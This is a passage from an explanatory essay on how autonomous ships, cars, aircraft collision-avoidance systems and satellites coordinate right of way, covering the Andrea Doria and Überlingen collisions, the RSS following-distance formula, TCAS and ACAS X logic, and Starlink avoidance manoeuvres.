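Either turn alone makes the pass safer, but together they put both ships in the same place just under nine minutes later. Each program would pass a test against a ship that held its course. Each would also pass a test against a copy of itself, because both copies would turn the same way, to starboard for A's program and to port for B's.

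Most disagreements about whether an encounter is head-on or crossing are harmless. If the courses actually cross, one ship has the other to starboard and should turn to starboard in either case. The second ship, which has the first to port, either turns to starboard too or holds its course, and both actions are compatible with the first ship's turn. The dangerous case is the one above, where each ship has the other slightly to starboard.

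The regulations also require a ship in any doubt about whether an encounter is head-on to assume that it is. This rule would have saved these two ships if B's program could represent doubt, but it uses a sharp cut-off at 4°. A designer could add a wide band of doubt, such as by treating everything within 10° as head-on. Two programs could still classify an encounter differently at the edge of the band, but at 4 miles this would happen only between ships already due to pass about 0.7 miles apart. This seems to me the obvious fix, but it works only if both builders make it.

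People have made the same mistake with far worse results. On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* and the Swedish liner *Stockholm* approached each other off Nantucket, Massachusetts, in an area of fog. Officers on each ship were tracking the other on radar. Those on the *Andrea Doria* expected to pass starboard to starboard and turned to port to widen the gap. The *Stockholm*'s officer in charge expected to pass port to port and turned to starboard. When the ships came into view, each crew turned harder in the direction it had already chosen. The ships collided, and 51 people died.

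Accounts differ over who misread the situation, and the owners settled before a court decided. The present Rule 19 discourages a turn like the *Andrea Doria*'s, since the *Stockholm* was ahead and the crew knew of it only from radar. The final turns are also a warning for designers, because a program whose first turn isn't working may turn further the same way, which doesn't help if the other ship is doing the same.

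### Three ships at once

Rules 14 and 15 refer to "two power-driven vessels", and Rule 17 to "one of two vessels", so their requirements can conflict when three ships meet. If three ships are each 4 nautical miles from the same point and heading for it at the same speed from directions 120° apart, each has one ship 30° off its starboard bow and another 30° off its port bow. None of them can both keep clear of the ship on its right, as Rule 15 requires, and hold its course for the ship on its left, as Rule 17 requires.

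If all three turn 30° to starboard, they circle the meeting point as if it were a roundabout and never come within 3.4 miles of one another. If any two hold their course, those two collide. The ships need a rule that the duty to yield outweighs the duty to hold course. An experienced officer would probably see this, but a programmer has to write the rule into an autonomous ship's software.

The regulations leave room for judgement. Under Rule 2, following the rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and in special circumstances a crew may need to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Rule 8 requires crews to act in ample time and with regard to good seamanship, but neither rule gives numerical thresholds.

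Suppose one builder's give-way ships begin their turn three minutes before the closest approach, and another builder's stand-on ships stop waiting and maneuver five minutes before it. Both choices are defensible, but when these ships meet, the one with priority will always move first, and the roles that Rule 15 assigned will have no effect.

Good seamanship also includes making one's intentions obvious. Under Rule 8, a ship should change course or speed by enough for another ship to notice by eye or on radar, and should avoid a succession of small changes. Many planning programs look for the smallest deviation that keeps a safe distance and recalculate it every few seconds. A ship steered by such a program would make a series of small changes, and another ship would have trouble telling whether it was giving way.

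Researchers have tested on the water whether autonomous craft can apply these rules to one another. Benjamin, Leonard, Curcio and Newman described an early trial in *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance Between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft* (2006), using several small craft that all ran the researchers' own method. Such a trial can show that a set of rules is workable, but it can't reveal the 4° and 6° problem, which appears only when two teams choose separately. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that ships with no crew aboard are still few, though the number in successful tests is growing. So meetings between different builders' ships must still be rare.

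### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* states that the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but is not mandatory. The text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

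Under the code, autonomous ships should comply with the existing right-of-way rules in the 1972 regulations, and they have no privilege over conventional ships. Rule 18 of those regulations requires a power-driven ship to keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre properly. If autonomous ships had a similar status, every crewed ship would have to yield to them, and when two autonomous ships met, each would rely on the other to yield.

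Under the code, decisions should be timely and within safe operating limits, and evasive action should not create another intolerable risk, but the code does not express the regulations in numbers. It also calls for simulation and for component, integration and system testing, all of which a builder can do using only its own system.

Every ship should also have a human master, on board or at a control centre ashore, who can intervene. This safeguard is limited in an encounter like the one above, because the master would have less than nine minutes to notice that two sensible turns were cancelling each other out.

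The code's fallback provision could also cause trouble between ships. When an autonomous ship leaves the conditions it was designed for, it should enter a predefined "fallback state", and its systems should be able to notify its own crew and remote operators. If the fallback is to stop, and the ship is the stand-on ship in a crossing, it will stop where the give-way ship was going to pass behind it. The code requires the fallback to avoid harm to other ships. To meet that requirement here, the designers would have to consider what the other ship expects, and the other ship would need to find out quickly that the plan had changed.

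The rules for autonomous ships are still open to change. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group will meet in December 2026 to plan a phase for gathering experience. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Its road map includes a template for collecting data in the meantime. If the template covers encounters between two autonomous ships, including near misses, IMO could learn how often their programs make conflicting decisions before the mandatory code takes effect.

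### A following distance for cars

Cars meet far more often than ships do, and at distances of metres. The best-known attempt to write their duties as mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aimed for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

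They also doubted that test driving could prove a car safe. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and any change to the car's software would mean starting over.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first produces a minimum following distance. Let *r* be the speed of the rear car, *f* the speed of the front car and *t* the rear car's response time. Let *a* be the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, *b* the weakest braking it will then apply, and *B* the strongest braking the front car might apply. The minimum distance is

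*d* = *rt* + ½*at*² + (*r* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *f*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it responds. The third is how far it travels while braking, from a speed that has meanwhile risen to *r* + *at*. The last is how far the front car travels before it stops.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², weakest braking of 4 m/s² and strongest braking of 8 m/s², the safe following distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. This is a gap of about two seconds, roughly what driving instructors teach.

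Much of that distance comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both braked at 8 m/s², about 13 metres would be enough. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, it would need about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values, because an extremely cautious choice would stop traffic from flowing normally.

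A short proof shows that this prevents rear-end crashes. Call a situation dangerous when the gap is below *d*. Once it is, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* for *t* seconds, and then must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped. The gap was *d* when the danger began, which is by definition just enough for this response, so the cars don't touch. The same argument applies the next time the gap closes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for movement along a lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the argument to sideways movement and proved that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, there are no collisions.

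### How two obedient cars can wait for ever

RSS avoids the contradiction that the three ships faced. A car works out its duty towards each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration, which also satisfies the others. This works because none of these duties requires a car to keep its speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a front car had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. The stand-on ship's duty to hold its speed causes the same kind of conflict.

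The drawback is that cars can satisfy every duty by standing still. Suppose two cars meet face to face in a street with room for one. RSS requires both to brake to a full stop. After that, while they remain too close, each may stay where it is or reverse, but neither may go forward. Both can therefore stay there indefinitely without breaking a rule, and the theorem still holds because they don't collide.

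The safe distance shrinks as the cars slow down, but this doesn't free them. With the values used above, two stationary cars facing each other need only about 0.75 metres between them. If they stopped further apart, both could edge forward until they reached that distance, and then they would be stuck with less room to manoeuvre.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which studies RSS using the logic of duties and permissions, describes it as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with a permission to drive assertively. A permission does not break a standoff, because both cars may decline to use it. The rule that right of way "is given, not taken" doesn't help either, since each car can keep giving it to the other.

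Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not mean these limits to be a complete driving system. They wanted cars to be agile and warned that overly defensive ones would block traffic. The planning software above RSS is supposed to get the car to its destination, and it could include a rule for reversing. But each company writes its own planner. If both cars reverse after ten seconds and then both advance, they will meet in the middle again.

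At junctions, RSS assigns priority based on the road layout, which often gives one route priority over another. A car on the lower-priority route may still pull out if the car with priority has room to stop. These rules determine who yields where a side road meets a main road, but not when two cars have an equal claim to the same strip of road, as with the robotaxis that blocked one another in Austin.

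### What IEEE 2846 adds

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that meets part of Mobileye's request for shared values. For common situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a driverless car's safety model must include, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it does not set values for them.

When companies choose different values, one company's cars may follow another's too closely. In the example above, a company that assumes cars in front never brake harder than 6 m/s² would have its cars follow at 32 metres instead of 40.4. If another company's car then braked at 8 m/s² and the follower managed only 4 m/s², the follower would have about 8 metres less room than it needed. Agreeing on what to assume reduces this danger, and publishing the values would reduce it further. But IEEE 2846 only covers what each car should expect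 of the others, not which of two waiting cars goes first.

### Road law

No single body makes the road rules for driverless cars in the United States. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) explains that the federal government traditionally oversees vehicle safety, states license drivers and local governments regulate how people use the roads. In Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, law professor Gregory Keating said of driverless cars that "they should be treated like any other licensed driver," but added that he didn't know what was going on in practice.

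On that principle, two driverless cars follow the same priority rules as two human drivers, whoever built the cars. These rules settle most encounters. At an American all-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so each must yield and the rule doesn't determine who goes first, as with the three ships. Drivers usually resolve this by waving or creeping forward.

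Some laws also cover narrow roads. On a slope too narrow for two cars to pass, California's Vehicle Code requires the driver going downhill to yield and, if necessary, back up to a wider place. This rule suits machines well because two cars can measure the slope reliably and the rule gives them different roles. It also includes a duty to reverse, which RSS lacks, but it doesn't help on a level street.

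Newer laws for driverless cars mostly deal with what happens after a crash or violation. According to *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, from the Czech outlet Volný, California police have been able since July 2026 to write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it to the state within 72 hours. In Britain, Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) describes a 2018 law under which the insurer pays for a crash that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. These rules give each company a reason to avoid crashes and violations, but a company can't use them to predict what another company's car will do.

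Federal standards could change this. In July 2026 the US road-safety agency NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). The opinion piece calls for a public "safety contract" covering how robotaxis behave around emergency crews, blocked lanes, school buses, cyclists and pedestrians. It doesn't mention encounters with other companies' robotaxis, but a standard rule for reversing on narrow streets would fit easily in such a contract.

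### Messages between cars

Radio messages could replace the driver's wave. The simplest kind broadcasts a car's position, speed and direction several times a second. NHTSA proposed requiring these broadcasts in new cars in 2017, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. They help a car detect another one behind a building, but add little in a standoff, where each car has already detected that the other is stationary.

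To negotiate, cars also have to exchange intentions. SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, has published a protocol, J3186, that lets vehicles propose a manoeuvre and answer one another's proposals. Radio messages can get lost, so the details of the exchange matter. If a car asks to go first and proceeds unless it receives a refusal, both cars may go when the refusal is lost. If it proceeds only after receiving an acceptance, a lost reply leaves both cars waiting, which is safer, and the first car can ask again.

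Even with a perfect radio link, cars need a rule for whose proposal wins, and companies have to agree on it before their cars meet. Without a rule, two cars could send each other requests at the same moment and both refuse. A company could also program its cars to refuse every request, which would give them the advantage of a driver who visibly never yields.

Under US rules for inland waters, a power-driven vessel going downstream with the current on the Great Lakes and certain rivers has right of way over one going upstream. In NOAA's text of the rules, the downstream vessel must also propose how to pass and start the exchange of signals. Cars on a level street have no current to settle who goes first, so they would need some other difference that both can check. A random number in each car's message would do, with the higher number going first.

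## Paired manoeuvres in the air: one climbs, the other descends

Every airliner has a transponder, a radio that answers queries from radar stations and other aircraft. Each transponder has its own numerical address, which gives airliners a tie-break that two cars on a level street lack. When two aircraft are seconds from a collision and their computers have both selected a climb or both selected a descent, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses these addresses to break the tie.

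TCAS is probably the most fully developed convention between machines in everyday use. But pilots have to carry out the manoeuvres the computers coordinate, and in 2002 one crew did the opposite of what its TCAS instructed.

### From a distance to an instruction

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart. TCAS is a last resort for when they fail, and it works without ground equipment. The United States has required it since the end of 1993, after a run of mid-air collisions and near misses, and Europe began to require it in 2000.

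*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer works. The computer queries nearby transponders, works out each aircraft's bearing, distance and closing speed, and reads its altitude from the reply. It then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, the crew gets a warning when this time falls below 48 seconds. If the time then falls below 35 seconds, the crew gets a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

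The time is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, recovered an example from a TCAS memory chip and printed it in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). When the warning sounded, the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots, which gives 50 seconds. The advisory followed when they were 7.11 miles apart, which gives about 36 seconds.

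Time is a better trigger than distance because closing speeds vary widely. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 960 knots close more than 9 miles in 35 seconds, while one overtaking another at 60 knots closes only 0.6 miles. That is uncomfortably close, so TCAS also applies a minimum distance when aircraft converge slowly.

After the warning, the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. The display is too imprecise to guide a manoeuvre, and the other crew would not know what the first crew was doing. TCAS never tells a crew to turn. After the advisory, the crew has five seconds to begin a climb or descent, usually at 1,500 feet per minute.

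The computer chooses between climbing and descending by projecting both options forward and comparing the vertical gaps they would produce. It avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude if it can, so the higher one normally climbs. In the German case, a difference of about 50 feet determined the choice.

The first unit to detect the threat chooses a direction and sends the other unit a message ruling out the same one, so if one aircraft is going to climb, the other must not. This resembles Lewis's rule for the interrupted telephone call, in which the two callers take different roles. If the other aircraft has an altitude-reporting transponder but no TCAS, its crew gets no advisory, and the aircraft with TCAS has to manoeuvre alone.

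Sometimes both units detect the threat at the same moment and both select a climb. Each then receives a message that conflicts with its own selection. If both reversed, they would conflict again, so only the unit with the higher address reverses. The BFU's report on the German case gives the two addresses, in base 16, as 894012 for a Boeing and 154F38 for a Tupolev. The Boeing's address is higher, so its unit would have reversed in a tie. The rule works even though the address is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb.

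The table below shows the effect of pairing manoeuvres when two aircraft are 50 feet apart in altitude and 35 seconds from meeting. Each crew that manoeuvres responds as TCAS expects. It waits five seconds, then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute. This shifts the aircraft by about 710 feet by the time the two meet.

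| Higher aircraft | Lower aircraft | Vertical gap when they meet (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,470 |
| Stays level | Descends | 760 |
| Descends | Stays level | 660 |
| Stays level | Stays level | 50 |
| Descends | Descends | 50 |

If the other crew obeys its advisory, a crew that ignores its own and stays level loses about half of the gap, while one that goes the opposite way loses nearly all of it. German guidance in 2000 already stated that pilots who decided against an advisory must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

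### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying west over southern Germany from Moscow to Barcelona, with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 carrying cargo and two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, had the same version of TCAS, and were being controlled from Zurich.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen and the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. He was also working at two adjacent desks because a delayed Airbus was approaching a regional airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict just over two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

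Both crews heard the traffic warning fifty seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their display for over a minute. In the Boeing, the copilot had just left his seat for the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. At 36 seconds, as he finished speaking and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down, both TCAS units issued advisories, for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated the encounter and found that following both advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart.

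The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties that night pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" Thirty seconds before the collision, the pilot flying pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped steepening. But the crew had not acknowledged the controller's first order to descend, so a second later he repeated it more firmly, and the pilot pushed the nose down again.

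The controller then warned the Tupolev's crew of traffic to their right, at two o'clock, but the Boeing was to their left, at ten o'clock. He saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not yet clearly show that the Boeing was descending too. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", but he did not hear them.

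Twenty-two seconds before the collision, the Boeing's TCAS called for a steeper descent, and the crew complied. The recorded altitudes suggest that the Tupolev was slightly lower by then, so the Boeing's steeper descent closed the remaining vertical gap. With eight seconds left, the Tupolev's TCAS called for a steeper climb while the plane was still descending. The Boeing's tail struck the Tupolev's left wing at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

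### Four sets of instructions

The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would have worked if the Tupolev had climbed. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev followed the controller while the Boeing followed TCAS.

Pilots also had to consider the international right-of-way rule, under which an aircraft gives way to another on its right, as ships do. Russia had published a different rule for aircraft on collision courses at the same height. A pilot was to descend if he saw the other aircraft on his left and climb if he saw it on his right.

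| Source | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Climb | Descend |
| Zurich controller | Descend | No new instruction |
| International right of way | Hold heading and speed | Give way |
| Russian rule | Descend | Climb |

Any of these could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it in time. German rules applied in that airspace, and the BFU concluded that right of way made no practical difference because neither crew could judge the other's path by eye at night. It did not list the Russian rule among the causes, but a crew used to that rule might have found the controller's order natural.

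The crews' documents did not clearly rank these sources. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, described TCAS as an aid and let pilots use their best judgement. ICAO warned that going against an advisory could bring the aircraft closer together, but put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance.

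The Tupolev's manual described visual lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. At Überlingen the crew could not follow both passages. Flight International summarised the guidance more harshly, saying that the manual, the Russian regulations and the manufacturer's guidance all ranked TCAS below the controller.

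In 1998, European regulators had published a leaflet advising pilots to follow the TCAS advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft. The Boeing's crew had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, whereas the Tupolev's crew had received only classroom lessons and a session in a parked aircraft. The BFU thought that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

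Better wording would not have fixed the problems in the control room. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004), written for Eurocontrol, puts more emphasis on the maintenance work and the lack of a proper risk assessment beforehand. If the controller had acted a minute earlier, neither crew would have received an advisory. But TCAS exists for times when a controller is late, so pilots will sometimes receive a late order and an advisory together.

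### The same conflict in Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with more than 670 people aboard nearly collided near the Japanese city of Yaizu. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were converging. He should have told the DC-10 to descend, but he cleared the 747 to descend instead. SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022) confirms that the TCAS advisories were coordinated, with the 747 instructed to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's captain obeyed, but the 747's captain continued to descend, and both aircraft were soon heading down towards the same point.

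The supervisor stepped in but called a flight that was not in the airspace, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*. The 747's captain could see the DC-10. He thought he had too little thrust to climb and might stall, so he pushed the nose down harder and passed below the DC-10 with a gap he estimated at 10 metres. The manoeuvre saved both aircraft but caused about 100 injuries on the 747.

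His fear of stalling was a reason not to climb, but not necessarily to descend. The DC-10 was following its own advisory, so if he had levelled off promptly, the two aircraft would probably have been several hundred feet apart, based on the table above.

Within months, FlightGlobal (2001) described how one crew had ignored TCAS while the other had obeyed it. Japanese investigators eventually asked for international rules that would give TCAS instructions priority over those from controllers. The collision over Germany had already happened by the time Fullbrook (2002) reported their request, and he noted strong parallels between the two incidents.

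### Putting the advisory first

On 1 October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whatever a controller had told them. ICAO changed its operating procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. In May 2004 the BFU was still asking ICAO to make the wording consistent across all its documents.

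Conventions are usually partly arbitrary, but ICAO's ranking of TCAS above controllers was not. If ICAO had put controllers first, the Tupolev at Überlingen would have obeyed the controller and descended. The Boeing's crew had no new order from him, so they would probably have followed TCAS and descended too. The rule would have worked only if the Boeing's earlier clearance to fly at 36,000 feet had also outranked TCAS, and then its crew could never have used TCAS to escape a controller's mistake.

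TCAS recalculates every second and instructs both aircraft at almost the same moment, whereas a controller speaks to one at a time. The BFU's main reason for giving TCAS priority over the controller was that an advisory appears only when the ordinary means of separation have already failed or are about to.

The ranking needs more than two levels. The Tupolev's manual sensibly put warnings of approaching ground above TCAS, because a pilot descending to avoid another aircraft could hit terrain. Controllers also need a rule. ICAO already told them not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported following an advisory, but at Überlingen that report came 23 seconds late and the controller missed it. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft transmit their advisories to the ground automatically.

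### Reversing the advisories

Even a clear ranking cannot guarantee that both crews obey. TCAS version 7, which both aircraft carried, could reverse a pair of advisories if the original ones were no longer working. A reversal at Überlingen would have directed the Tupolev to keep descending and the Boeing to climb.

Version 7 could reverse the advisories only if the new manoeuvres promised a bigger gap than the original ones, at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. The aircraft that would now climb also had to be more than 100 feet above the other already. It never was, because the two were descending at almost the same altitude. The designers had set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. TCAS therefore could not reverse the advisories in the situation that a disobedient crew was most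 likely to create.

Engineers had developed a modification for this before the accident. Eurocontrol simulated it and found that TCAS would have issued a reversal in time to prevent the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew responded. After further work, the modification became part of version 7.1, whose standard came out in 2008. This version checks whether two aircraft are staying within 100 feet of each other while both climb or both descend, and reverses the advisories if so. Europe required version 7.1 on existing airliners by December 2015.

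Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old instruction meant that a crew should climb or descend less steeply, but some crews did the opposite.

### How often crews follow advisories

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, measured how crews responded to climb advisories by comparing the advisories with radar tracks around Boston in the mid-2000s, after the precedence rule had taken effect. Only about one crew in eight responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Nearly two-thirds moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and about a quarter moved in the wrong direction.

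Some of the pilots who went the wrong way could probably see the other aircraft and saw no danger. Many advisories near airports concern small aircraft that would have passed safely anyway, so the figures may not apply to airliners at cruising altitude.

Slow responses are less worrying than responses in the wrong direction. If both crews in the earlier table wait ten seconds instead of five and reach only half the expected vertical speed, each still moves about 300 feet, and the gap grows to about 650 feet. If both respond on time and at the expected speed but one goes the wrong way, the gap stays at 50 feet. Training should therefore put direction before speed. Automation can help with both, and Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the advisory.

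### ACAS X

The planned successor to TCAS is ACAS X, which the FAA has developed with Lincoln Laboratory and others. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand and patched them as problems emerged, as with the reversal logic. For ACAS X, they describe how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and assign a penalty to each bad outcome. A computer then works out the best advisory for every situation in advance and stores the results in large tables.

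The calculation starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. If an advisory given ten seconds before a collision fails to prevent it 20% of the time, the expected penalty for alerting is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. The penalty for doing nothing is 1, so the table entry is "alert", with a penalty of 0.21.

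At 20 seconds, there is only a chance *c* that the conflict will persist. If an advisory issued this early would fail 1% of the time, the expected penalty for alerting now is 0.01 + 0.01*c*. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.21*c*, since the system can still alert at ten seconds. The two are equal when *c* is 5%, so the table entry is "alert" above that and "wait" below it.

The real tables cover many combinations of altitude difference, vertical speeds, time remaining and current advisory. The model includes the chance that a pilot responds late or not at all, and it applies a separate penalty to reversals. In flight, the unit's imperfect sensors can't determine the exact situation, so the unit averages the entries for the situations it might be in and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

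With this method, engineers exercise much of their judgement in setting the penalties and building the model. If they set the penalty for alerts too low, pilots will get more needless ones and may start to ignore them. If the model overestimates how obedient pilots are, the tables will be wrong in a way that is hard to spot by reading them.

An ACAS X unit and an older TCAS unit can pair their manoeuvres even though they may calculate quite different things. Unlike the two ships that turned into each other, they exchange the same kind of message to rule out a direction and use the same addresses to break ties. If a TCAS unit with priority has already chosen to climb, the ACAS X unit gives climbing a prohibitive penalty and chooses among the remaining options.

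Many drones cannot climb at 1,500 feet per minute, so ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, can also call for turns. Two aircraft meeting head-on separate if both turn right, like the robots in the corridor, but to separate vertically, one has to climb while the other descends. A drone can also carry out an advisory without waiting for its remote pilot, which removes the delay that TCAS has to allow for. Small drones generally carry no transponder, so their version, ACAS sXu, has to rely on other radio links and sensors.

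RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published the standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018, for larger drones in 2020 and for small drones in 2022. Manufacturers then have to build units and get them approved, and operators have to install them. In 2026 most airliners still carry TCAS, so an aircraft with ACAS X will usually have to coordinate with the older system.

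## Announcing plans in advance: satellites and delivery drones

About 35 seconds before two aircraft would meet, TCAS selects which one climbs. Satellite operators have to act much earlier. Two satellites crossing at right angles 550 km up approach each other at almost 11 km per second, so 35 seconds before meeting they are still about 375 km apart, but most have thrusters far too weak to help in the time left. Their operators predict where each satellite will be over the next few days and change any path that looks dangerous. Changing planned paths before they bring two vehicles dangerously close is called *deconfliction*. Companies that fly delivery drones do the same for flights lasting a few minutes.

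The method depends on operators sharing their plans, and many satellite operators don't. Those who do still need a way to decide which of two satellites moves.

### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

The US military tracks objects in orbit with ground radars and telescopes, which typically observe each object only a few times a day. Analysts fit an orbit to these observations, use it to predict the object's path, and estimate how wrong the prediction might be. A satellite's operator usually knows its position more accurately, and only the operator knows what manoeuvres are planned. Operators can use this information to produce an *ephemeris*, a table of the satellite's predicted positions that may account for planned manoeuvres.

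A screening service compares the predicted paths and warns operators of close approaches, or *conjunctions*. The next step is to estimate the probability of a collision. Let *d* be the predicted miss distance, *s* the standard deviation of the error in the prediction, and *R* the combined radius of the two satellites. If the error is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability is about

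*P* = (*R*²/2*s*²) × e^(−*d*²/2*s*²).

Suppose *R* is 10 metres and *s* is 200 metres. Then even a predicted direct hit has only a 1 in 800 chance of happening. At a predicted miss of 450 metres, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 10,000, the usual threshold for a manoeuvre. At 820 metres it is about 3 in 10 million.

SpaceX uses that last figure as the threshold for Starlink, its internet constellation. In a filing to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses Starlink, SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day. The threshold is over 300 times stricter than the usual one, but in the example it would make a satellite dodge only about 3.3 times as often. This is because it extends the distance at which the satellite dodges from 450 to 820 metres, and the number of passes within a given distance grows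 with the square of that distance.

A strict threshold also helps when the data are poor. If the error in the example is 5 km instead of 200 metres, a predicted direct hit has a probability of only 2 in a million. An operator using the 1 in 10,000 threshold would do nothing, because the formula gives a low probability when the satellites' positions are poorly known. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues similarly that two encounters with the same probability may call for different actions if one estimate rests on stale data. He notes that several teams at the European Space Agency (ESA) typically start preparing a manoeuvre when the probability crosses 1 in 10,000, whereas Starlink satellites can manoeuvre autonomously.

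The number of Starlink manoeuvres has risen quickly. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 for the six months to November 2024 and 144,404 for the next six, and Altagrove gives 148,696 for the six after that. The count is a poor measure of danger because part of the rise reflects a growing fleet and a stricter threshold for manoeuvring. SpaceX also listed the ten satellites that its own dodged most often. Together they caused 13,541 manoeuvres in the latest period, about one in eleven. Five were Chinese, four belonged to the imaging company Satellogic and one to Belgium's Aerospacelab.

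With early warning, a satellite can avoid a collision with a much smaller change in speed. At 550 km, speeding a satellite up by 1 cm per second lifts it by about 37 metres half an orbit later. It also makes the satellite fall behind where it would have been by about 170 metres per orbit, or 2.6 km in a day. Opening a gap of 1 km within half an orbit takes a change of about 27 cm per second, roughly 70 times the change needed with a day's notice.

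### Manoeuvres without notice

On 6 October 2026 SpaceX described two cases in which another operator's satellite changed course unannounced (Tesla Mag, *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*, 2026). In one, on 1 October 2025, STARLINK-32710 was due to pass another satellite at a distance of about 9 km. The other satellite manoeuvred four and a half hours before the pass, which cut the predicted distance to 57 metres. SpaceX detected the change within an hour and moved its satellite to widen the gap to 1 km.

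SpaceX's *Stargaze* gives an earlier account of what appears to be the same encounter, with rounder figures of about 60 metres and five hours. Stargaze is the company's tracking system, which detects passing satellites with the cameras that Starlinks use to determine their orientation from the stars. SpaceX thought that a slower process, or one that needed human approval, might not have worked in time.

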